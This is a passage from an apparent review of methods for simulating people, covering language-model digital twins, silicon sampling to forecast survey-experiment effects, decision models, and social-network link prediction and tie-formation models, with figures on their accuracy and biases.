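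At the population level, Chiron predicted the direction of an effect correctly in 90.5% of cases across 15 held-out studies. Its average error in Cohen's d (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.224, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for the general-purpose models.

Much of this large difference could come from the spread of answers rather than the effect of the treatment. Suppose a treatment raises people's average answer by half a point and the standard deviation is 1.25, so that d is 0.4. A language model that predicts the same half-point rise but gives answers with a standard deviation of 0.25 would produce a d of 2.0. Its error would be 1.6 even though it predicted the rise correctly. Correcting the spread makes Chiron more useful for estimating how many participants an experiment needs, but not necessarily better at choosing between treatments.

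The paper is a preprint, and Chiron's makers also designed the tests. They chose which studies to hold out and how to prompt the competing models, which might have done better with different prompts. The held-out studies already had published results, which may have appeared in the training text of Chiron's starting model. Ye and colleagues have released the model and data, so other researchers can test it on unpublished experiments.

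Such tests would need each participant's answers as well as the averages, because different populations can have the same averages and standard deviations. For example, published averages from a negotiation experiment may not show whether the people who trusted their opponent most also made the largest concessions, so a synthetic population could match every published number and still get this relationship wrong.

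## Can a language model stand in for a particular person?

Cross-Centaur predicted people slightly better when given their choices from another task, but each record covered just one task. Other researchers have tried to model individuals from much more information, such as all of a person's Facebook likes, a two-hour interview, or answers to more than 500 questions.

### Personality from Facebook likes

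Before language models could answer questions in someone's place, researchers used simpler software to estimate personality. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared such software with people's friends. Their sample was 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The software estimated each trait, such as extraversion, from the pages a volunteer had liked:

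trait score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the person liked a particular page and 0 otherwise, and each b is a weight. According to *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, Youyou and colleagues chose the weights with LASSO regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to zero, which makes the model less likely to overfit the data. Youyou and colleagues also split the volunteers into ten groups and predicted each group with a model fitted to the other nine.

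The software's estimates correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for estimates by Facebook friends who filled in a questionnaire about them. Only a spouse came close to the software's accuracy, according to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality*. The software's estimates also predicted facts about people's lives, such as substance use, better than the friends' did.

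The software had an advantage over the friends because it had been trained on thousands of other questionnaires, from which it learned how people who like certain pages tend to rate themselves. The friends had no such training. A trait score also summarises many answers, so it is easier to predict than a single answer or action, such as whether an outgoing person will go to a particular party.

### How researchers build a twin

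The 2015 software could estimate only the characteristics its makers had trained it on, whereas a digital twin can attempt any question that fits in a prompt. To build one, researchers paste what they know about a person into the prompt, usually an interview transcript or a list of questions with her answers. They then add an instruction to answer as she would, a new question and its possible answers. One model can imitate a thousand people if it gets a different prompt for each.

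Park and colleagues asked the model up to four questions at a time and required it to repeat a listed option word for word, so that a program could compare its answer with the person's real one. If the prompt included survey answers, they first removed the ones they were about to test. Peng and colleagues' prompts contained about 128,000 characters on each person, but a summary a tenth as long worked about as well.

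### A thousand interviews

In 2024, Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults to talk to an AI interviewer for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script from an existing study, the American Voices Project, and made up its own follow-up questions. It asked people to tell the story of their lives, then moved on to subjects such as work, family and race. The participants also completed a personality questionnaire, economic games played for real money, and much of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

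The study became known for the figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later, not that the agents gave the same answers as people 85% of the time. Agents given only demographic information scored about 70% on the same measure.

Park and colleagues have repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer language model, and now report the share of exact matches. The table shows their results for 150 survey questions. The last two columns, calculated from their results, show accuracy divided by retest accuracy and the share of the gap between the most common answer and the retest that was closed.

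| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by retest | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing the most common answer for everyone scores 75% after dividing by the retest accuracy. The original agents, which used GPT-4o, matched 65.2% of men's answers and 65.9% of women's on these questions, so they closed only about 30% of the gap between that guess and the retest accuracy. The interviews still helped a great deal. With only demographics, GPT-4o matched 56.2% of answers, which was worse than guessing the most common one.

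The extra information did not help with the economic games, in which people decided, for example, how much of $5 to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with interviews and survey answers were off by an average of 0.29. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21.

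### New questions for the same people

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes Toubia and colleagues' public dataset for building digital twins of more than 2,000 Americans. Participants spent an average of 145 minutes answering over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. On questions left out of the prompts, the twins were 71.7% accurate, which is about 88% of the participants' own test-retest accuracy. However, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

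Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, then invited the same participants to 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. *Science Advances* published the results in 2026. The accuracy figures below include partial credit for near misses.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
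|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of extra answers did not statistically significantly improve accuracy over the 14 demographic facts. They raised the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still low. If people's answers and the twins' answers follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.2 means the twins would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

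Accuracy can be high when the correlation is low because people's answers are often close together. If everyone rates an advertisement 3, 4 or 5 out of 7, a model that always predicts 4 has an accuracy of at least 0.83, although it can't tell anyone apart. And information with a weak correlation can't improve accuracy much, even if a model uses it perfectly. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, the best straight-line forecast reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) to

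√(1 − r²)

of its former size, where r is the correlation. With r = 0.2, the result is 0.98, so the error falls by only 2%.

Small changes in accuracy can also hide a useful improvement. For a question about how little control people felt they had, the full prompts raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The average error therefore fell from 10.8% of the scale to 9.3%, a drop of about a seventh.

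Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to find out whether the earlier answers contained enough information. For each outcome, they trained XGBoost on some participants' answers and used it to predict the other participants' answers. Even when it was trained on 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. Much of the difficulty therefore probably lies in the data, since hundreds of answers about personality and reasoning may reveal little about whether someone will share a certain article. The twins, which saw no answers to the new questions, matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people and the accuracy of one trained on about 75.

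### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also described five patterns in the twins' errors. Their explanations for these patterns are partly speculation, because they did not control how developers trained the underlying language models.

The twins' answers varied too little, with a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the same language model gave with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real people's answers (0.252). This is probably because the model starts from a typical answer and doesn't adjust it enough for the personal information. But when that information is weak, it makes sense to stay somewhat close to the average, because such forecasts then have smaller errors for individuals.

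Peng and colleagues also concluded that the twins relied on demographic stereotypes, because their answers were even closer (0.132) to those of twins given only the demographic facts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both sets of answers came from the same language model and would probably resemble each other more than they resembled human answers even without stereotyping. The rise in correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 is evidence that the model made some use of the person's other answers.

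Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. These people may have written more of the text that language models learn from. They may also be more consistent, which would make them easier for any method to predict. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy of twins given interviews and survey answers differed by 2.7 percentage points between education groups, and the participants' own consistency over two weeks differed by 3.5 points.

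The twins' answers tended to show more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of algorithms that select job applicants than their human counterparts' answers did. These differences could come from the training text, later training in which people rate a model's answers, or the developer's standing instructions to the model.

The twins were also too rational and too well informed. They tended to know the correct answers to factual questions that people got wrong, probably because a language model has trouble ignoring what it has learned. In a newly designed experiment, they did not show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, but they showed it strongly in a classic version, probably because the training text included descriptions of the original experiment.

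### Why the two studies differ

Part of the difference comes from the measures. Park and colleagues emphasise correlations within one person, which tend to be higher than the correlations across people that Peng and colleagues report. For personality, the interview agents built with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.77 across each person's five traits but only 0.48 across people. The 0.48 is lower than the 0.56 that the 2015 software achieved from Facebook likes, although the participants differed and that software had trained on other people's scores. For the economic games, the agents' correlation across people averaged 0.09.

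The test questions in Park and colleagues' study were also closer to the information already in the twins' prompts. Peng and colleagues objected that outsiders could not judge this overlap because the interview transcripts are private. Park and colleagues have since screened all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated an interview question. Related information remains, however. When they had Claude Opus 5.5 check 200 transcripts, it found that participants had stated their answers to 10.5% of the remaining questions in the interviews, and had stated or implied their answers to 41.4%.

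Twins built from survey answers had the same advantage. For example, a prompt might include someone's view on sex between young teenagers when the test question was about sex before marriage. In a test with 100 participants, GPT-4o's accuracy was 64.3% when only the test question was removed from the prompt and 60.2% when its whole block of related questions was removed. Using related answers is fair, since a good friend would do the same. But a twin's score on one subject is weak evidence of how well it will do on a subject the person never discussed.

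The kind of behaviour being predicted probably explains the difference better than the choice of interviews over surveys, since the two did equally well in Park and colleagues' study. Attitudes to religion or abortion are often settled and come up in conversation, while a reaction to an unfamiliar news article may depend on details that no interview covers. Claude found a basis for predicting someone's play in the economic games in only 5.5% of cases, which fits the twins' poor results there.

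Park and colleagues also tested for some of the distortions in their own data. Twins given interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person on 73% of survey questions and with a generic simulation on 64%, whereas Peng and colleagues had found closer agreement with the generic simulation. Richer prompts reduced seven of eight statistical distortions by 46% to 64%, but did not reduce excessive rationality in the games. Three of the authors later co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. An independent test of interview-based twins on new questions like those in the Columbia study would therefore be valuable.

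### Newer models and fine-tuning

Newer language models brought moderate gains in one study but not in another. Park and colleagues gave several OpenAI models the same interview prompt for 50 participants, and accuracy rose by 5 percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, reaching about 70%. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data, but the best correlation on their outcomes, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT.

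Fine-tuning was more successful in Park and colleagues' study. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model than the leading ones, improved from 69.0% to 75.2% when they trained it on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the test questions. The same training with only demographics gave 62.2%, so the gain depended on detailed information about each person. In the economic games, the model was too rational before fine-tuning and too generous after it.

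This kind of fine-tuning requires hundreds of people to answer the test questions first, and by then a researcher may already know how the population responds. Gradient-boosted decision trees, trained on other people's answers in the same way, reached 72.6% without a language model. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that most tests of twins measure how well they predict answers, which doesn't show how many human participants a study could do without. If the twins' errors all lean the same way, adding a thousand more twins will make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate.

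## Can AI forecast how a population will respond?

If digital twins' errors are all in the same direction, their average answer will be wrong, but their forecast of how people will respond to a change may still be close. Suppose 40% of people support a new tax, and 44% support it after reading an argument in its favour. If the twins forecast 52% without the argument and 57% with it, their forecasts are 12 and 13 points too high, but they overestimate the effect of the argument by only one point.

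### How simulated respondents work

With simulated respondents, a language model generates answers in place of a sample of people. Argyle and colleagues introduced the method, also known as silicon sampling, in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 short backstories based on real participants in American political surveys and compared its answers with the participants' own.

To simulate an experiment, a researcher first writes many profiles that together resemble the population. The researcher then puts each profile into a prompt with the material that one group of participants would see, such as the argument for the tax, and the question they would answer. Other prompts leave the argument out. The predicted treatment effect is

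predicted effect = average simulated answer with the argument − average simulated answer without it

A real participant can't forget the argument after reading it, so experimenters have to compare different people. A simulation can put the same profile in both groups, so chance differences between the groups don't affect the result.

### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested this method in a July 2026 study in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose their analyses after seeing the results. GPT-4 received profiles listing age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology.

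The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects in an earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. To check whether GPT-4 was recalling results, the researchers separately analysed studies that had not been published or posted before its training data ended. The correlation remained high for these studies and was also high for language models that anyone can download.

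GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. According to the economist Steve Bickley, it estimated them to be about twice as large as they were. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 2, 3 and 5 percentage points, and a model predicts 4, 7 and 10. A campaign could still use the forecast to pick the best message. But a researcher who planned an experiment for an effect of 10 points instead of 5 would recruit only a quarter of the participants needed, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

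Halving these forecasts would give 2, 3.5 and 5, which is almost right. But nobody knows in advance how much to shrink a forecast about a new topic, because the exaggeration varies between studies. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier work in which the exaggeration ranged from twofold to tenfold.

The forecasts were also less accurate, with lower correlations, for a second collection of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large studies that test many treatments at once. This may be partly because a megastudy compares treatments with the same goal, such as different reminders to get vaccinated, and the differences between them can be tiny. The collection also included field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life rather than how they answer a survey.

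Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on field experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 chose the correct outcome about 78% of the time across 319 published experiments, but did worse on experiments about gender or outside Western countries. The 78% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score for always predicting that the treatment worked. Some of the results may also have been in GPT-4's training data.

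### Comparison with human forecasters

People find these results hard to predict too. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people and, on the megastudies, comparable to pooled expert forecasts. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* notes that the human forecasters also overestimated the effects. Combining GPT-4's predictions with the human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so GPT-4 and the forecasters must have made partly different errors.

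*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a similar match on one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, released a few months before GPT-4, so one language model's success is weak evidence that another will succeed.

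Experts' forecasts are not always hard to match. Grossmann and colleagues (2023) asked teams of social scientists to forecast monthly changes in American society over the following year, including changes in life satisfaction and political polarisation. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the next value would equal the last one, or than the pooled forecasts of ordinary people. Their task differed from GPT-4's because no experimenter controlled what happened during the year, so they had to anticipate events as well as people's reactions. A language model would face the same difficulty.

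### False positives and narrow answers

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) reran 156 experiments from leading social science journals on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. The effects they produced were two to three times as large as those in humans, and they reproduced fewer results on socially sensitive topics.

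Simulated answers that vary too little can also make an effect appear in a simulation when a real experiment would find none. Suppose two groups of 200 people differ by 0.15 in their average answers on a seven-point scale. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of 0.15. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error, so they would not report an effect. If simulated answers have the same averages but a standard deviation of only 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.05, and the same difference, now three times its standard error, is significant. Adding thousands more simulated respondents also shrinks the standard error and can make the difference significant.

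Language models can also make a population look more left-wing than it is. When von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2026) predicted German votes with GPT-3.5, now a very old model, the forecasts leaned towards the Green and Left parties. They captured typical voters but missed more complicated reasons for a vote. Stanford University (2025) also lists sycophancy as a known problem, meaning that a model tends to give answers that are likely to please. In the *Nature* study, accuracy was broadly good across American groups but somewhat better for white people and Republicans, which suggests that not every error favours the left.

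### Training on 210 experiments

Fine-tuning a model on people's actual answers is one way to get more realistic variation. Kolluri and colleagues built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 American social science experiments. They used 170 of the experiments to train two models, which they called Socrates, and tested them on the other 40.

The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between predicted and real distributions on those 40 experiments (lower is better). The last row estimates how far a new sample of people would typically be from the original one.

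| Source of the predictions | Distance | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers spread evenly along the scale | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Socrates, based on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Another sample of people (estimate) | 0.125 | not given |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen predicted the distribution of answers no better than an even spread would. Socrates closed two-thirds of the gap between an even spread and another human sample, while GPT-4o closed a little over a third. Fine-tuning also made predictions for individuals less accurate, which can happen when a model reproduces the spread of answers.

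The results were much better when Kolluri and colleagues held out only some conditions of an experiment, so that the model had trained on answers to the same question. The distance fell to 0.063, lower than the 0.090 they estimated for another sample of people. But many treatments change people's answers only slightly, so a model could do well by repeating the distribution it had seen in the other conditions, which would amount to predicting that the new treatment has no effect. A researcher choosing between treatments therefore needs to check how well the model predicts the differences between them, as well as the distributions.

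Chiron, the model trained partly on synthetic respondents, addresses the same lack of variety.

### Decision models

A newer kind of AI system, the decision model, takes a situation, a question and a list of options, and directly gives each option a probability without writing any text. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, compared ten decision models with eight language models. The human data came from a survey about household spending, five economic games, and an experiment in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at various wages.

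They used two kinds of score. One measured how closely a model's distribution of answers matched people's. The other, which they call a Turing test, compares a random answer from the model with one from a person, and the model wins if its answer is the more common one among people. Suppose 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A model that always chooses A wins 50% of the time, whereas a randomly chosen person wins only 31% of the time against another (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2). On this test, the model scores higher than people do because it never gives an unusual answer.

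In the spending survey and the job experiment, the four decision models that ranked highest on a general benchmark matched the distribution of people's responses better than every language model. In the games, they matched it better in 79 of 80 comparisons. All but two language models matched the spending survey responses worse than a rule that gave each of the seven answers an equal probability. On the Turing test, the two kinds of model were roughly even in the survey, and the language models won more often in the games.

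The job experiment is the most useful of the three for judging policy forecasts, because it measures how choices change. As the flexible job paid less, people moved gradually to the standard one, but the language models tended to switch all at once. An employer using one of them to estimate how many applicants would give up $2 an hour to work from home might get an answer of nearly all or nearly none. The leading decision models produced a smoother and more accurate curve.

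But 25% to 30% of the real applicants seemed to choose at random, and hardly any of the models did. Saxena and colleagues removed this inattention before comparing the curves, so a forecast of what applicants would click would be less accurate than the comparison suggests. They also warn that all the models may have encountered the human results in training. Developers built decision models for jobs such as prioritising customers' requests, so a probability of 60% may mean the model's confidence in an option, not the share of people it expects to choose it. The two happened to be fairly close in these tests, but fine-tuning on human choices, which Saxena and colleagues recommend, would give a better reason to expect them to be close elsewhere.

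Decision models have a clearer advantage in cost. Saxena and colleagues estimate that simulating 10,000 people over 50 periods would cost $3 to $9 with the cheapest leading decision model and $25 to $600 with the language models they priced.

### Can anyone validate a forecast about something new?

The researcher Dokyun Lee doubts that any of these models can be trusted in the situations where people most want forecasts. Stafford, who reports the argument from a talk by Lee, explains it using pairs of situations and outcomes. Suppose a model has learned how much 10% and 20% taxes on sugary drinks reduce consumption. Repeating either result is recall, and estimating the effect of a 15% tax is interpolation. Predicting the effect of rationing sugar is extrapolation, and success at the first two tasks is no evidence that the model can do this one.

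Lee's main point is that forecasts are most valuable in new situations, where there are no data to test them against. Leakage can also make models look better at extrapolation than they are. Stafford concludes that forecasts for truly novel situations will sound plausible but be useless.

The unpublished studies in the *Nature* paper are evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because GPT-4 predicted their results well and could not have recalled them. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes another test on new material. Monsa, Zohar and Arzy had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one based on a psychiatric manual and the other on an astrology textbook, and predict the average answer to each question. When 600 people later completed them, the correlations between predicted and real averages were 0.71 and 0.85. However, correlations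 across questions are easier to get than correlations across people.

However, even an unpublished survey experiment in which Americans read a political message resembles hundreds of earlier ones, so Lee could reasonably call GPT-4's success interpolation. If accuracy declines in less familiar situations, that would also explain the weaker results on megastudies and non-Western field experiments, although those studies may be harder for other reasons.

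His point about validation applies to every forecaster, including human experts. Researchers cannot check a forecast before the event, but they can collect forecasts about many situations that were new at the time and measure how accuracy changed with unfamiliarity. A good record on new health messages is a much better reason to trust a forecast about the next health message than a forecast about how a country would respond to its first lockdown. "Useless" is therefore too strong for moderately new situations, but companies such as Simile that promise forecasts for any situation would need evidence that the tests so far do not provide.

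### Correcting simulations with human answers

A researcher who isn't sure whether to trust a simulation can ask some real people and use their answers to correct it. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, analyse experiments in which a model predicts everyone's answer but researchers collect real answers from only some of the people. The simplest version is

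corrected effect = simulated effect for everyone + (real effect − simulated effect) among the people who answered

Suppose a model simulates 10,000 members of a survey panel and predicts that a message will raise support by 10 points. The researchers then run the experiment on 400 randomly chosen members. The message raises support among them by 4 points, but the model's prediction for the same 400 is 9. The corrected estimate is 10 + (4 − 9), or 5 points. The correction removes the model's bias, however large, because the random sample shows how wrong the model tends to be. The correction would not work if the 400 were volunteers who cared about politics.

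The corrected estimate is right on average, but so is one based on the 400 people alone. The simulation is worth adding only if it makes the estimate more precise. If researchers give the simulation the best possible weight and simulate far more people than they survey, the variance of the estimate falls to about

1 − r²

of what it would be without the simulation. Here r is the correlation between predicted and real answers across people within each group. With a correlation of 0.7, the 400 people would be worth about 784. With the correlation of about 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, they would be worth only about 417. Giving such weak predictions full weight, as in the example above, could even make the estimate less precise than ignoring them.

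The high correlation in the *Nature* study was across treatment effects, so it supports using simulations to choose what to test on people, for example by simulating fifty messages and testing the most promising five. It does not mean that simulations can replace most participants. Kolluri and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about a tenth of an experiment's participants gave most of the improvement in predicting the rest, so data from a small pilot study can also improve the simulations.

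Publishing simulated results without such checks could make later forecasts worse. Josef Brüderl, a sociologist quoted in taz, fears a cycle in which findings from synthetic data shape the next generation of synthetic data.

### Companies that sell simulations

Market researchers and political campaigns can already buy simulated respondents. Three of the researchers behind the thousand interviews co-founded Simile. According to Stafford, the company says it is developing a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". Aaru sells simulations of whole populations. These companies can answer questions within hours, and they may have data or methods that outside researchers lack.

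Independent tests of the general approach don't support a claim as broad as Simile's. GPT-4 ranked treatments well in American survey experiments but overestimated their effects, and the Columbia twins study found only weak correlations for individuals. Neither study directly measured the accuracy of Simile's or Aaru's products, which could be more or less accurate than the models the researchers tested.

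A customer should also ask what an accuracy figure measures. A company could truthfully report a correlation of 0.9 with a published survey if its model had been trained on the results, or if the figure was a correlation across questions. Some services depend on another company's language model. Bickley points out, about research with such models, that they can change or disappear without notice. If the model has changed, a test from last year may not describe the current product.

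A more convincing test would let an outside group choose the questions, including some about new products or policies, and have the company submit its forecasts before anyone surveyed the public. The group could then compare the company's errors with those of pooled human forecasts and of a real survey that cost the same.

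## How are social networks, and what spreads through them, modelled?

Each simulated respondent answers alone, but real people discuss a new tax with friends and colleagues, and some change their minds as a result. To forecast where opinion will settle, a modeller needs to know who talks to whom and how much one person's view affects another's.

### Predicting new ties

Link prediction means forecasting which new ties will form in a network. Social media companies use it to suggest people a user may know. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004), in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, tested many methods on records of which physicists had written papers together. They gave each method the collaborations from 1994 to 1996 and had it predict which new pairs would write a paper together between 1997 and 1999.

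Most of the methods score every unconnected pair and predict ties between the pairs with the highest scores. The simplest score is the number of contacts two people share. The Adamic–Adar score also takes into account how many contacts each shared contact has:

score(x, y) = Σ 1 / ln(number of contacts of z), added up over every contact z that x and y share

A shared friend with 3 contacts adds 1/ln 3, or 0.91, to a pair's score, while one with 100 contacts adds 0.22. Somebody who knows 100 people may know these two from different parts of her life, so sharing her as a friend is weaker evidence that they will meet. Two people who share one friend with 3 contacts therefore score higher than two people who share three friends with 100 contacts each (0.91 against 0.65).

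In condensed matter physics, 1,150 pairs among 1,253 active researchers began working together. A pair picked at random had a 0.147% chance of being one of them. Of the 1,150 pairs with the highest Adamic–Adar scores, 92 began working together, compared with 69 of the 1,150 pairs with the most shared contacts. The Adamic–Adar score was therefore about 55 times as accurate as random guessing, but 92% of its predictions were wrong. The highest accuracy of any method in any of the five fields was about 16%.

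One reason for the low scores is that 83% of the new pairs in condensed matter physics had no co-author in common, so neither method could find them. The Katz score can find such pairs because it adds up all the paths between two people, giving longer paths less weight. It did about as well as Adamic–Adar in this field. But some collaborations begin for reasons outside the network, such as a physicist moving to another university.

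A comparison with chance can also mislead. Predictions based on shared contacts were 6 times better than chance for researchers at two computer science conferences, and 147 times better for a database covering many subjects. Random guesses in a broad database mostly pair people from unrelated fields, so they are easy to beat. The test was also somewhat easier than a real forecast, because it included only researchers who wrote at least three papers in each period, and nobody in 1996 could have known which researchers would do so.

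### Estimating why ties form

Link prediction can be useful without explaining why ties form. Two pupils with a mutual friend may become friends because he introduced them, or because all three play football. The second is an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Both introductions and homophily produce groups in which everyone knows everyone else, so a modeller has to estimate both effects together to tell them apart.

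Robins, Pattison and colleagues (2007), in *An introduction to exponential random graph (p*) models for social networks*, describe one way to do this. An exponential random graph model gives a probability to every possible network y among a fixed group of people:

P(y) = (1/κ) × exp(η₁g₁(y) + η₂g₂(y) + …)

Each g counts a pattern in the network, such as ties, ties between two girls, or triangles of friends. Each η measures how much more or less common that pattern is than expected from the rest of the model, and κ makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating κ exactly would require summing over every possible network, which is impossible even for a small school class. Researchers therefore simulate networks and adjust the η values until the average counts in the simulated networks match those in the real one.

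The parameters are easier to understand for a single tie. Suppose η is −2 for ties and 0.8 for triangles. If everyone else's ties stay the same, the logarithm of the odds that two pupils are friends is

−2 + 0.8 × (number of friends they share)

This gives a 12% probability of friendship with no shared friends, 23% with one and 40% with two. If the researcher adds a term for playing the same sport and the 0.8 coefficient for shared friends drops to nearly zero, then shared interests explain most of the triangles. But the model can only include interests that somebody recorded. If nobody asked about football, the model will attribute the footballers' friendships to introductions by shared friends.

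Researchers check the model by simulating networks from it and comparing them with the real network on features they did not fit, such as how many steps separate two typical pupils. Robins and colleagues warn that models with a simple count of triangles are unsuitable for many real networks. Newer versions, in which each additional shared friend matters less than the one before, do much better.

An exponential random graph model usually describes a network at one moment. The actor-oriented model, which Tom Snijders developed, describes how it changes between surveys. Snijders, van de Bunt and Steglich, in *Introduction to Stochastic Actor-Based Models for Network Dynamics*, explain that one person at a time gets an opportunity to add a tie, drop a tie or do nothing. The model scores the network x that each option would produce for person i:

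f_i(x) = β₁s₁(x) + β₂s₂(x) + …

Each s counts something about the person's ties, such as how many of the friends she names also name her. The logit rule, used earlier for gambles, then turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers choose the β values that best reproduce the changes between surveys.

Snijders and colleagues fitted the model to a Dutch class of 26 pupils aged 11 to 13, who named their good friends four times during a school year. They then calculated what one girl would probably do next. In the table, "weight" is the probability of each change relative to doing nothing.

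| Possible change | Classmates it could involve | Weight for each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a girl who names her back | 3 | 0.41 | 9% |
| Drop a girl who doesn't | 2 | 3.42 | 48% |
| Name a girl who already names her | 1 | 0.59 | 4% |
| Name another girl | 10 | 0.29 | 20% |
| Name a boy | 9 | 0.20 | 13% |
| Do nothing | none | 1 | 7% |

She is most likely to drop one of her two one-sided friendships. In this class, being named back added 0.71 to the score for starting a friendship but 2.13 to the score for keeping one. The example assumes that none of her friends know each other, so it leaves out the tendency to befriend friends of friends.

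These models are designed more to test explanations than to make forecasts. They assume that people change one tie at a time and that these changes depend on the present network, not its history. They therefore can't represent two people deciding together to start a project. Snijders and colleagues recommend groups of between about 20 and a few hundred people, because in larger groups many members don't know of each other.

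An extended version models ties and behaviour together. If pupils who smoke tend to have friends who smoke, they may have chosen friends like themselves or copied the friends they had, and only copying would spread smoking through the class. A single survey can't separate the two explanations, but repeated surveys can show whether the friendship or the smoking tends to come first.

### What graph neural networks add

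Someone using the Adamic–Adar score has already decided which feature of a network matters. A graph neural network learns this from examples. It starts with a list of numbers for each person, which may represent age, interests or the text of posts, and updates every list in rounds:

new description of a person = F(old description, average of her contacts' descriptions)

After one round, the description contains information about her friends, and after two rounds, about their friends as well. To predict a tie, the model combines two people's descriptions into a score. Training adjusts F so that pairs with a real tie score higher than pairs without one. The model uses the same F for everyone, so it can handle social networks with millions of people and include newcomers.

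But averaging can lose information that the older scores use. If six people form a ring, each connected to two neighbours, and nothing else is known about them, they all have the same description, so the basic graph neural network gives every pair the same score. Yet the Adamic–Adar score is 1.44 for people two places apart, who share a friend, and zero for people on opposite sides of the ring, who don't. In 2018, Muhan Zhang and Yixin Chen addressed this problem by giving the neural network the small piece of the social network around each pair, with every person labelled by their distance from the two. A graph neural network has the clearest advantage when much is known about people besides their ties. A sociologist can also learn far less about why ties form from its parameters than from the β values in the Dutch class.

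### Finding someone's partner

The shape of a network can also reveal what kind of relationship two people have. In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013) took about 1.3 million Facebook users who had listed a partner, hid each partner's identity, and tried to find that person among the user's friends. Each user had at least 50 friends, so a random guess would be right at most 2% of the time.

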